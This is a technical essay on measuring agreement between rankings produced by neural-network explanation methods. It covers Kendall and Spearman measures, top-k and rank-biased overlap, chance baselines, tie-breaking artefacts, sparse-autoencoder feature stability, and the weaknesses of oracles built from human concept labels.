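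Even the bottom of the list means different things for different methods. A regression weight of 0 means the concept has no effect. A TCAV score of 0 means that a step towards the concept doesn't raise the class score for any image, so the concept may have a strong negative effect. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, subtract 0.5 from a score much like TCAV's so that zero means "irrelevant". This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking.

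### The measures

Write $r_a(i)$ for the position of item $i$ in list $a$, and suppose that both lists rank the same $n$ items without ties. The Kendall tau distance is the share of pairs that the two lists put in opposite order:

$$d = \frac{\text{number of pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Many papers instead report Kendall's coefficient $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Without ties, those shares are $1-d$ and $d$, so $\tau = 1-2d$. Results from Pfau and colleagues match this formula to within rounding. They trained a network on tissue slides, measured how much its output changed when they altered each slide's contrast by 3 percent, and tested whether concept methods could rank the slides by that sensitivity. Their own method put 92 percent of pairs in the right order, so $d$ is 0.08 and $\tau$ should be 0.84. They report 0.85.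 TCAV got 45 percent of pairs right, which gives a $\tau$ of −0.10, and they report −0.09.

Spearman's correlation uses how far each item moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \big(r_a(i)-r_b(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because of the square, one item that moves ten places costs as much as a hundred items that each move one place. The mean difference in normalised rank has no square. For a chosen set of items $S$, it is

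$$m = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{|r_a(i)-r_b(i)|}{n}$$

where $S$ can be every item or only those at the top of a reference list.

Top-$k$ overlap counts the items that the two lists share among their first $k$, ignoring order. Some authors divide this count by $k$. The Jaccard similarity divides it by the number of distinct items in the two top-$k$ sets combined, so if the lists share $o$ items, it equals $o/(2k-o)$. If two lists share 5 of their top 10 items, their overlap is 0.5 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.33, although both values describe the same 5 shared items.

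Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues introduced in 2010, combines the overlaps at every depth and gives most weight to the top. With $A_j$ and $B_j$ for the first $j$ items of each list, it is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p^{\,j-1}\,\frac{|A_j\cap B_j|}{j}$$

Rank-biased overlap models a reader who starts at the top of the lists and, after each item, continues to the next with probability $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the reader gets through ten items on average. The measure can compare lists that share only some items, and Corsi (2024) notes in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that it is widely used to compare search engine results.

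### Six items and two candidate lists

Suppose the reference order is A B C D E F. List 1 is B A C D E F, which swaps the top two. List 2 is A B C F E D, which gets the top half right and reverses the bottom half. List 1 has one pair out of 15 in the wrong order. List 2 has three, because it reverses every pair among D, E and F. The last column gives the average for a random ordering, which the next part derives.

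| Measure | List 1 | List 2 | Closer to the reference | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance (lower is better) | 1/15 = 0.07 | 3/15 = 0.20 | List 1 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 0.77 | List 1 | 0 |
| Mean rank difference, all items (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.11 | List 1 | 0.32 |
| Mean rank difference, A to C only (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0 | List 2 | 0.32 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | List 2 | 0.17 |
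| Top-3 overlap | 3 | 3 | Tie | 1.5 |
| Top-4 overlap | 4 | 3 | List 1 | 2.7 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.97 | List 2 | 0.78 |

List 2 has the higher rank-biased overlap for every $p$ between 0 and 1. List 1 is wrong only at depth 1, but that depth carries the most weight.

Which list is better depends on how it will be used. A developer looking for a shortcut in a classifier reads only the first few concepts, so top-$k$ overlap at that depth or rank-biased overlap fits best. Most people seem to read explanations this way: 21 of the 25 data scientists that Krishna and colleagues interviewed called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at five to ten. A lender who must state two reasons for refusing credit needs the top two, and both lists are perfect on those. Someone who wants to drop the least useful measurements from a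 model needs the bottom of the list to be right, so Kendall distance is a better guide than any of the top-weighted measures. If the only question is whether salary matters more than credit score, checking that one pair is enough.

Evaluators should fix the depth $k$ before they see the results. List 2 scores higher at $k=1$, the lists tie at $k=2$ and $k=3$, and list 1 scores higher at $k=4$, so an evaluator who chooses $k$ afterwards can decide which list comes out ahead.

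### Lists that contain different items

Published explanations often list only a few items, so two lists may not contain the same ones. In the runway example, O-CBM's top two were plane and fuselage, and Y-CBM's were plane and clouds. Neither list ranks both fuselage and clouds, so the ordinary Kendall distance cannot be computed.

The standard method, from Fagin and colleagues in 2003, places every missing item somewhere below the listed ones and then compares how the two lists order each pair. Fuselage therefore ranks above clouds in O-CBM's list and below clouds in Y-CBM's, so that pair counts as a disagreement. Both lists rank plane above the other two concepts, so they disagree on one of the three pairs.

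A pair is harder to judge when one list contains both items and the other contains neither. If Y-CBM's top two had been sky and clouds, its list would not show how it orders plane and fuselage. The evaluator has to choose a penalty for such pairs. It is usually zero, which assumes the lists agree, or one half, which assumes either order is equally likely. For those two lists, the total disagreement is four out of six pairs with a penalty of zero and five with a penalty of one half.

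Measures that average positions need a position for each missing item. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, compare two conventions for search results. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains six relevant ones, and a system returns ten documents, with relevant ones at positions 2, 3 and 8. An optimistic evaluator puts the other three at 11, 12 and 13, for an average position of 8.2, while a pessimistic one puts them at 998, 999 and 1,000, for an average of 502. Diaz and colleagues prefer the pessimistic convention because under the optimistic one a system can improve its score by returning few results or none. Likewise, an explanation method that names only one concept would look close to almost any reference if the evaluator placed the reference's other concepts just below it.

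### What chance alone would give

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected for unrelated lists. A random ordering agrees with a given list on the order of each pair of items half of the time, so the expected normalized Kendall distance is 0.5 for a list of any length, and the expected Spearman correlation is 0.

For top-$k$ overlap, take any of the $k$ items at the head of one list. It has a chance of $k/n$ of falling in the top $k$ of a random list. Adding this up over $k$ items gives an expected overlap of

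$$k\cdot\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

The overlap expected by chance grows with the square of $k$, so an overlap that looks good at a large $k$ may be close to chance. Piratla and colleagues tested four concept methods on a bird classifier with 112 attributes. On average, each method's top 20 shared between 3.9 and 5.2 attributes with the top 20 from a reference based on human labels. Two random selections of 20 would share an average of $400/112$, or about 3.6.

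The mean difference in normalised rank expected by chance depends on which items are included. It is about 1/3 over all the items of a long list, but nearly 1/2 for items at the very top of the reference, because a random ordering puts them halfway down the list on average. For the top 20 of 730 concepts, it is 0.49. The rank-biased overlap expected by chance is $(1-p^n)/\big(n(1-p)\big)$ when both lists contain the same $n$ items. With $p=0.9$, this is 0.09 for 112 items but 0.78 for six, so list 1's score of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks.

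The average distance for random orderings also doesn't show how much those distances vary. Of the 720 possible orderings of six items, 49, or about 7 percent, are at least as close to the reference as list 2 by Kendall distance. Only 6 are at least as close as list 1. Random distances vary less for longer lists. With 112 items, their standard deviation is about 0.03, so a distance of 0.4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Pfau and colleagues suggest checking for chance agreement with a permutation test, which shuffles one of the lists many times, computes $\tau$ for each shuffle, and measures how often a shuffled list does as well as the real one.

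### Ties sorted by the alphabet

All of this assumes that no two items have the same score. Many concept methods set most scores to zero to keep the explanation short. In Piratla and colleagues' study of a scene classifier, only 20 to 30 percent of U-ACE's weights were non-zero. Their sorting procedure puts concepts with equal scores in alphabetical order.

Suppose two methods score ten concepts: bed, car, door, field, grass, lamp, road, sky, tree and wing. One gives a positive score only to "wing", and the other only to "tree". They have no positively scored concept in common, but breaking the ties among the other concepts alphabetically makes their lists look similar. The first list begins wing, bed, car and the second begins tree, bed, car. They share two of their top three concepts, compared with 0.9 expected by chance, and their Kendall distance is 17/45, or 0.38, which also looks better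 than chance.

The effect doesn't go away with longer lists. Suppose two methods each give non-zero scores to a random quarter of the concepts, chosen independently. For about 32 percent of pairs ($0.75^4$), both methods score both concepts zero, and alphabetical tie-breaking puts those pairs in the same order in both lists. The lists disagree on half of the remaining pairs on average, so the expected distance is 0.34 instead of 0.5.

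The evaluator can avoid this by breaking ties at random, repeating the comparison many times and averaging the results. Another option is tau-b, a version of Kendall's coefficient that leaves tied pairs out of the count and adjusts the denominator to match. In the ten-concept example, tree and wing are the only pair untied in both lists. The methods order them oppositely, so tau-b is −1/9 and the apparent agreement disappears. For their Kendall comparison, Piratla and colleagues kept only the concepts with a non-zero weight in the reference. This removes the pairs tied in both lists, but ties that remain in one list are still broken alphabetically.

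Search researchers have had the same problem with rank-biased overlap, and commonly broke ties at random or by document ID. Corsi derives three versions of the measure that handle ties explicitly, and finds that their scores can differ substantially from the original's.

### The disagreement problem

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues gave the name "the disagreement problem" to the question of how often explanation methods agree. Of their 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen those methods conflict. The researchers derived six measures from the interviews. Four compare the top $k$ features. The first of these checks only whether the features are the same, and the other three also require the same position, the same sign, or both. The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by Spearman correlation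 and the other by the share of pairs in the same order, which is $1-d$.

They then ran six attribution methods on several kinds of model. For a small network that predicts a defendant's risk category from seven features, with $k=5$, they report somewhat higher agreement on which features are in the top five and on the order of pairs than on the other measures. Chance alone would produce that pattern. Two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random sets share 5/7 of their features (0.71) on average. Two random lists put half of all pairs in the same order on average, but only one feature in seven in the same position.

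The results on news articles can be more informative, because an average text had about 44 words and the comparison used the top 11. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of the top words matched in position, which is low but possibly still above the 2 percent expected by chance. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large image segments, while two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

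On the tabular data, methods with similar formulas agreed. The plain gradient consistently matched SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, consistently matched Integrated Gradients, which contains a similar multiplication. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

The team also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which one they would rely on. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33 percent), and that one explanation fitted their intuition (32 percent), which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their work, 12 (the study's headline 86 percent) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Only two of the 14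 said they would measure faithfulness.

The methods in that study are now old, but the problem remains in newer work. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the problem that attribution methods contradict one another. It tests the methods on small, hand-built networks whose mechanism is fully known, instead of comparing them with each other.

### From agreement to truth

Disagreement does tell us something definite. Suppose two methods claim to rank the same quantity, and some correct ranking $T$ exists that nobody knows. If lists $A$ and $B$ put a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them must differ from $T$ on that pair. Counting over all pairs gives

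$$d(A,B) \le d(A,T) + d(B,T)$$

So if two lists are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.2 or more away from the true ranking $T$. Agreement between two lists doesn't show that either is close to $T$, because two identical lists have a distance of 0 even if both are the exact reverse of $T$.

A common formula can produce a common error. One of the cases in *XAI-Units* concerns features whose value of zero carries meaning, such as a heart rate of zero. Let a model's risk score be

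$$f = \max(0,\ 40-h) + 0.1\,a$$

where $h$ is heart rate and $a$ is age. A 50-year-old with no pulse scores 45, and 40 of those points come from the heart rate. Gradient×Input multiplies the heart rate's gradient of −1 by its value of 0 and gets 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the heart rate and a reference value, so if the reference is also 0, it gets 0 too. Both methods give age a score of 5. Their lists and even their numbers match exactly, and both imply that the absent pulse had nothing to do with the risk score. The plain gradient disagrees with them and correctly puts heart rate first. In this case the cure is to choose a better reference: with a reference heart rate of 70, Integrated Gradients gives the heart rate its full 40 points. But nothing in the agreement between the two methods would prompt anyone to look for it.

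Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their mistakes are independent. Suppose two methods each find the most important of ten concepts 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine concepts, then they are right about 95 percent of the time when they name the same concept. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 60 percent of the time. Agreement alone is not enough to tell these situations apart, so one has to look at how the methods work or test them where the answer is known.

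Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This may be a reasonable goal, and a model trained this way might be easier to explain. But the agreement would not be evidence that the explanations are correct, because the model was trained to produce it.

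### Running the same method again

A method can give stable results that have no connection with the model. For example, a method that lists the concepts in alphabetical order for every model and class is perfectly stable. Researchers nonetheless often rerun a method with a different random seed, the number that fixes a computation's random choices, and treat stable results as a good sign.

An evaluator can easily detect a method that is stable but uninformative by also running it where the results ought to differ. For example, a method that ranks items alphabetically gives the same list for "runway" as for "coast", and the same list for an untrained network. Stability is worth reporting only alongside such a comparison.

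Real methods can also be stable for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Piratla and colleagues estimated O-CBM's concept directions a hundred times with different seeds and data splits. They then compared the $k$ concepts whose directions varied least with the $k$ concepts the model encodes best, as judged by classifiers trained on human labels. Among 215 concepts, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0, 0.08 and 0.21 for $k$ of 10, 40 and 80. Two random sets would score about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.23, so the rise with $k$ is no better than chance, and a direction's stability between runs did not indicate how well the model encoded the concept. U-ACE's margins, which come from a formula instead of repeated runs, scored 0.11, 0.29 and 0.36.

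Much of the recent evidence on seeds concerns sparse autoencoders. The features in an autoencoder's dictionary come in no particular order, so researchers have to match up the features before comparing two dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity. Each feature has one direction that detects it in the hidden state and another that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

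Two dictionaries from separate runs on a small language model with 160 million parameters, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 percent of them. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. With nine dictionaries of the small model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the hidden state and not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

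In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other 95 runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. Roughly 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies differ in model, layer and dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' decoder directions. The matching procedure probably doesn't explain the gap, since both teams tried one-to-one pairing and nearest-neighbour matching, and the choice made little difference.

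Random directions would be very unlikely to match at 0.7. The best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a similarity of about 0.14 in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a better check by repeating the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well on the untrained network, so in this case checking whether features reappeared revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

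Stable features also contributed more to the reconstructed hidden state and to the model's next-word predictions. The team deleted random groups of features and measured the damage to both. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how seldom the unstable ones are active, but this still did much less damage than deleting the stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

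That is decent evidence that reappearance tracks something real on average, but the most stable dictionary isn't necessarily the best. The table compares four types of autoencoder with broadly similar sparsity (the number of features active at once). Explained variance measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the hidden state, where 1 is perfect.

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
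|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these four rows, reconstruction gets worse as stability improves, so choosing by stability alone would mean picking the type that captures the least of the hidden state. But the two don't always conflict. With more features active, JumpReLU matched a TopK dictionary's explained variance of 0.902 with about a third as many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that had reappeared across many runs, then trained it briefly, and it reconstructed the hidden state almost as well as an ordinary one. Its high stability isn't independent evidence of its quality, because they selected its features for stability.

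Both studies also used the same training data in the same order in every run, so only the autoencoder's initial weights differed. A feature that reflects a quirk of the data would therefore appear in every run.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every feature that fails to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data by summing eight features at a time from a known set of 100 in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found something close to the right plane, but there are many ways to choose directions within a plane, and different runs chose different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where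 each run's unstable features, as a group, occupied much the same part of the space. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. But in the artificial data, an evaluator who accepted only features that reappeared would have rejected most of the 20 in the plane, even though those features were used to make the data.

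## An oracle made from human labels

Comparing explanation methods with one another doesn't show which is right, because two lists that agree can both be wrong. A common response is to make one list with resources the other methods lack, such as human labels or far more computation, and use it in place of ground truth. An explanation used this way is called an oracle.

The word sounds more authoritative than it should. In theoretical computer science an oracle always answers correctly, but in interpretability the word only means that the reference had an advantage. (An "activation oracle" is something else again. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it is a method that needs testing, not a reference to test against.)

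### Oracle, baseline and upper bound

A candidate's distance from an oracle reflects both the candidate's errors and the oracle's, whereas its distance from the ground truth reflects only its own. Suppose the correct order of three concepts is A B C and the oracle gives A C B. A candidate that gives the correct order disagrees with the oracle on one of the three pairs, while a candidate that copies the oracle's mistake gets a perfect score. The comparison therefore cannot show that a method is better than the oracle.

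A baseline is a simple method that a new one should beat on some independent test, so being far from a baseline isn't a flaw. An upper bound is the highest score anyone could expect under the conditions of the test, not an explanation.

These roles are easy to confuse because one procedure, fitting a weighted sum of human concept labels to a network's outputs, has filled several of them. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the first half of a new explanation method. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) calls nearly the same fit "Baseline". Piratla and colleagues use a version of it as the oracle.

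The appendix to *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, also proposes an upper bound. The researchers reset the last layer of a scene classifier and retrained it on the probe dataset to imitate the classifier's original predictions. The new layer could use all of the network's internal features, yet it matched only 63.7 percent of predictions on one probe dataset and 75.7 percent on another. An explanation restricted to named concepts is unlikely to do better. These figures are better read as estimates of how much a linear fit can learn from those particular photographs. They are not a strict upper bound, as the researchers call them, because the original last layer would match every prediction using the same features.

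### How the oracle works

Piratla and colleagues explain a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier trained on the Places365 collection to recognise 365 types of scene. They study 50 of those classes and use 730 concepts. Their probe datasets are ADE20K and PASCAL, two collections of photographs in which people have marked objects and parts of objects.

For each photograph $x_i$, the human labels give a list $a(x_i)$ of ones and zeros, one for each concept, where 1 means that the concept is in the picture. The network gives a logit $f_k(x_i)$ for scene class $k$, which is its raw score for that class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The oracle is a lasso regression from the labels to the logit. A lasso in its standard form chooses an intercept $b$ and a weight $w_j$ for each concept to minimise

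$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_k(x_i) - b - w\cdot a(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the squared error over the $N$ photographs. The second term is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the total absolute weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of concepts. Sorting the concepts by weight gives the reference ranking.

Treating closeness to this ranking as a sign of quality relies on an argument with two premises:

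1. Human labels are the best available scores for the concepts.
2. A sparse linear fit on those labels shows which concepts the model uses.
3. Therefore an explanation that comes closer to the fit is a better explanation.

### Are human labels the best concept scores?

Human labels are usually reliable for saying what is in a photograph. Y-CBM's list for "runway" included "candlestick", which may have come from a mistake in CLIP's concept scores. A person labelling photographs of runways would not make that mistake, so an oracle made from human labels avoids it.

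An explanation is about the network, which may represent a concept poorly or not at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a linear classifier for each concept on the internal features of an image network. They scored each classifier by normalised average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures containing the concept above the others, and is adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts normally used to explain scene classifiers, against 37.5 percent for the scenes themselves. For birds, the median was 2.3 percent for attributes such as throat colour, against 65.9 percent for the species.

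These numbers fit poorly with the usual account of concepts, in which a network recognises a toilet and a shower and concludes from them that it is looking at a bathroom. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent. Interpretable basis decomposition, a published method, explained that class with toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). All five were harder to recognise than the bathroom. The same was true for "kitchen", and all ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among their top five that was harder to recognise than the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

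The comparison somewhat favored the scene scores. They came from a network trained for that task, while a single linear layer predicted each concept from features learned for a different task. Using features from a scene-trained network instead made no significant difference. Some concepts also had few positive examples, so the test probably exaggerates the gap. It still gives good reason to doubt that a network contains anything as clean as the human label for "screen door".

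The oracle doesn't account for how well the network encodes a concept. If screen doors often appear in pictures that the network classifies as bathrooms, the fit can give "screen door" a high weight even if the network barely encodes screen doors. A method that correctly leaves the concept out then scores lower. U-ACE is designed to shrink the weights of concepts that the network encodes badly, so the comparison may sometimes penalise it for correctly shrinking them.

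A more recent proposal relies even more heavily on the labels. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) study post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which are built by taking a trained network, finding a direction for each concept much as TCAV does, and training a new last layer on the resulting scores. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between the weights of that last layer and a table in which annotators recorded how far each concept applies to each class. They call this table the ground truth, and a similarity of 1 is a perfect score.

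Suppose there are four bird species, and the annotators say that only the first two have a red crown, so its row in the table is $(1,1,0,0)$. If the model's weights for "red crown" are $(2,2,0,0)$, the similarity is 1. If they are $(1,1,-1,-1)$, it is 0.71. The second set of weights is the first with 1 subtracted from every entry. This lowers the scores of all four species equally, so the predicted probabilities are identical. The measure can therefore change when the model's behaviour doesn't. It also has the opposite fault, as human-drawn outlines do, because the table stays the same if someone replaces the model with one that recognises birds by their background.

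The oracle of Piratla and colleagues is a clear improvement in this respect. They fit it to the network's own logits, so a different network yields a different reference. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, and "snow" is one of the labelled concepts, the oracle can detect that reliance.

Aysel and colleagues also propose a narrower check that is easier to defend. If an explanation attributes the prediction "rhinoceros" to a horn, there should be a horn in the photograph. Human labels are well suited to this check because it concerns what is in the photograph. In many cases, the concepts that their post-hoc model ranked highest were not there.

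### Does the fit show what the model uses?

One way to test this premise is to count how often the fit matches the network's prediction. *ELUDE* did this for a ResNet-18 scene classifier of the same kind, using ADE20K, and raised the difficulty in steps. The upper bounds in the table come from retraining the last layer, as before.

| Task | Predictions matched using human labels | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
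| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% | 78.0% |

Six of the 112 available concepts were enough to explain how the model distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes. Sky, tree and building counted towards "outdoor", while floor, wall and ceiling counted towards "indoor". This explanation is hard to fault because it is short and reproduces nearly everything the model does.

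With 16 groups, the fit missed more than half of the predictions. It recovered 99 percent of the cases that the network classified as "home or hotel" and none in seven other groups, including "mountains, desert or sky", possibly because ADE20K has many photographs of homes and few of some other places. With all 365 scenes and a larger set of 660 concepts, the network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each, and the fit never predicted 46 of them. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise birds, the fit matched 26.6 percent of predictions.

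The 50 scene classes in Piratla and colleagues' study are at the fine-grained end of this range. Their fit targets logits, while *ELUDE*'s targets the predicted class, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a weighted sum of labelled objects leaves out much of what such a network does, and a ranking drawn from that sum can't include what the sum omits.

Fitting logits also introduces a small problem, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities. If a network raised all 365 logits by 2 whenever it detected sky, a separate fit for each class would show sky as evidence for every scene, including "basement", even though the predictions would be unaffected.

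Even a fit that matched every prediction would establish only a correlation. If a network recognised bathrooms by their tiles and nobody had labelled tiles, the fit would attribute its predictions to toilets and showers instead. Checking for this requires a network whose real weights are known. *ELUDE* includes one, a concept bottleneck model that predicts a bird's species from a weighted sum of 112 attribute scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted human labels to the model's outputs, then compared the fit's ten most important attributes for each species with the ten that the model weighted most heavily. On average, two of the ten matched, compared with 0.9 expected by chance.

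This is the most direct evidence available on the premise, and it is evidence against the oracle. The researchers suspect that the model's score for an attribute such as "black throat" also carries other information that helps identify the species. If so, the model's weight on that score and the fit's weight on the human label refer to somewhat different things, and both could be right. The fit was also poor, matching only 29.4 percent of this model's predictions. These points may partly explain the result, but neither supports using the label-based ranking as a standard.

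The lasso also makes the reference ranking somewhat arbitrary. Suppose every photograph with a plane also shows its fuselage, so the two columns of labels are identical. If the two weights must add up to 3, then giving all of it to "plane", all of it to "fuselage" or 1.5 to each produces the same predictions and the same penalty, so the result depends on the software. "Fuselage" may rank near the top, or it may get zero weight and join the many other zero-weight concepts, which Piratla and colleagues place in alphabetical order.

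### One network, two sets of photographs

If the fit showed what the network uses, it should give about the same answer on any reasonable set of photographs, because the network stays the same. The 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a single scene classifier with ADE20K and PASCAL. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | From ADE20K | From PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
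| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |

The results of other methods also depended on the dataset. The researchers labelled 123 neurons by the concept that each responded to most, once with each dataset, and about half of them got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with PASCAL. They also computed TCAV's concept directions from each dataset for 32 fairly common concepts. Each direction was good at detecting its concept within its own dataset, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

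This is partly because the photographs themselves differ, as well as their labels. PASCAL's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on the bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show the whole bedroom. Some concepts are also much more common in one dataset. Dogs appear in 12 percent of PASCAL photographs and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20K.

With the lasso, that difference alone can decide whether a concept makes the list. Suppose that in both datasets the presence of a dog goes with a logit that is higher by 5, and that dogs are unrelated to the other concepts. If a share $p$ of the photographs contain a dog, the formula above gives "dog" a weight of

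$$w = \max\Big(0,\ 5 - \frac{\lambda}{p(1-p)}\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the weight is about 4.5 on PASCAL and exactly zero on ADE20K. The network responds to dogs the same way in both cases, but dogs are so rare in ADE20K that a nonzero weight would reduce the average error by less than it would add to the penalty. Rescaling the labels so that every concept has the same variance would reduce this effect but not remove it.

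Concepts that are missing altogether are a more extreme case. In PASCAL, Piratla and colleagues found that only 215 of 720 concepts had two or more positive examples. The other 505 have at most one, which leaves almost nothing to fit, so their weights will be zero or close to it whatever the network does.

Piratla and colleagues measured how far each explanation's ranks moved between the two datasets. The shift was 0.41 for the oracle and 0.19 for U-ACE. The oracle's shift is large, since unrelated rankings would differ by nearly 0.5. If one ranking is correct for both datasets, at least one of the oracle's two rankings must differ from it by about half the oracle's shift, 0.2 or more.

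Piratla and colleagues criticise earlier methods because their explanations are unstable when the dataset changes, and present stability as one of U-ACE's advantages. By that criterion, U-ACE is better than the oracle they use to judge it, because the oracle shifts the most between datasets. Piratla and colleagues may well be right about U-ACE, but it is hard to treat such shifts as a sign of error and also use the oracle as the standard of quality.

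Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. They concede that this is hard to find, because few large collections of photographs come with concept labels.

### How the four methods scored

The main comparison uses the mean difference in normalised rank over the oracle's top 20 concepts. A random ordering would average 0.49. U-ACE came closest to the oracle on this measure, ahead of TCAV, O-CBM and Y-CBM.

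The results look less impressive when the whole order counts. Piratla and colleagues report Kendall distances over the concepts to which the oracle gives a non-zero weight. O-CBM and Y-CBM both score near 0.5, which is what a random ordering would get. The distance alone doesn't show whether the two methods capture almost nothing about how these concepts compare, the oracle has the order wrong, or both.

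Piratla and colleagues also report, to their credit, that tuning the baselines nearly closed the gap with U-ACE on one of the measures. This suggests that at least part of U-ACE's lead came from ordinary settings and not from the error margins that are its main idea. Such results are common in machine learning, where researchers often give a new method more careful attention than its rivals.

On the bird classifier, TCAV's top 20 attributes included an average of 5.16 of the oracle's top 20, and U-ACE's included 4.51, compared with 3.57 by chance. A method that matched all 20 would beat chance by 16.4 attributes, while TCAV beat it by 1.6 and U-ACE by 0.9. Averaging over many species can make even a small improvement over chance statistically significant, but an explanation whose top 20 contains one more correct attribute than a random draw is not much use.

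The order of the methods also differs here, with the older TCAV ahead. TCAV learns its concept directions from human labels, and the oracle is made from human labels too, so TCAV may be ahead because labels help or only because it shares a source with the oracle. The oracle is also doubtful on birds if it resembles the bird fit in *ELUDE*, which matched about a quarter of the network's predictions. Overlap with such an oracle, whether high or low, is weak evidence of a method's quality.

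### Twenty wrong concepts at the top

The main measure would be flawed even with a perfect oracle, because it depends only on where the candidate ranks the oracle's top 20 concepts and doesn't take into account which concepts are in the candidate's own top 20.

Take the oracle's ranking and insert 20 nonsense concepts at the front. The oracle's first concept moves from place 1 to place 21, its second moves from 2 to 22, and so on. Each of the 20 moves by exactly 20 places, so the score is

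$$\frac{20}{730} = 0.027$$

This is better than the score of every method Piratla and colleagues tested. A developer who read the first 20 concepts in the list would not find a correct one.

The next table compares this list with some others. The last column shows how many of the oracle's top 20 are also in the candidate's top 20.

| Candidate ranking of 730 concepts | Mean rank difference (lower is better) | Correct concepts in its top 20 |
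|---|---|---|
| The oracle's top 20 in reverse order | 0.014 | 20 |
| Twenty nonsense concepts, then the oracle's top 20 in order | 0.027 | 0 |
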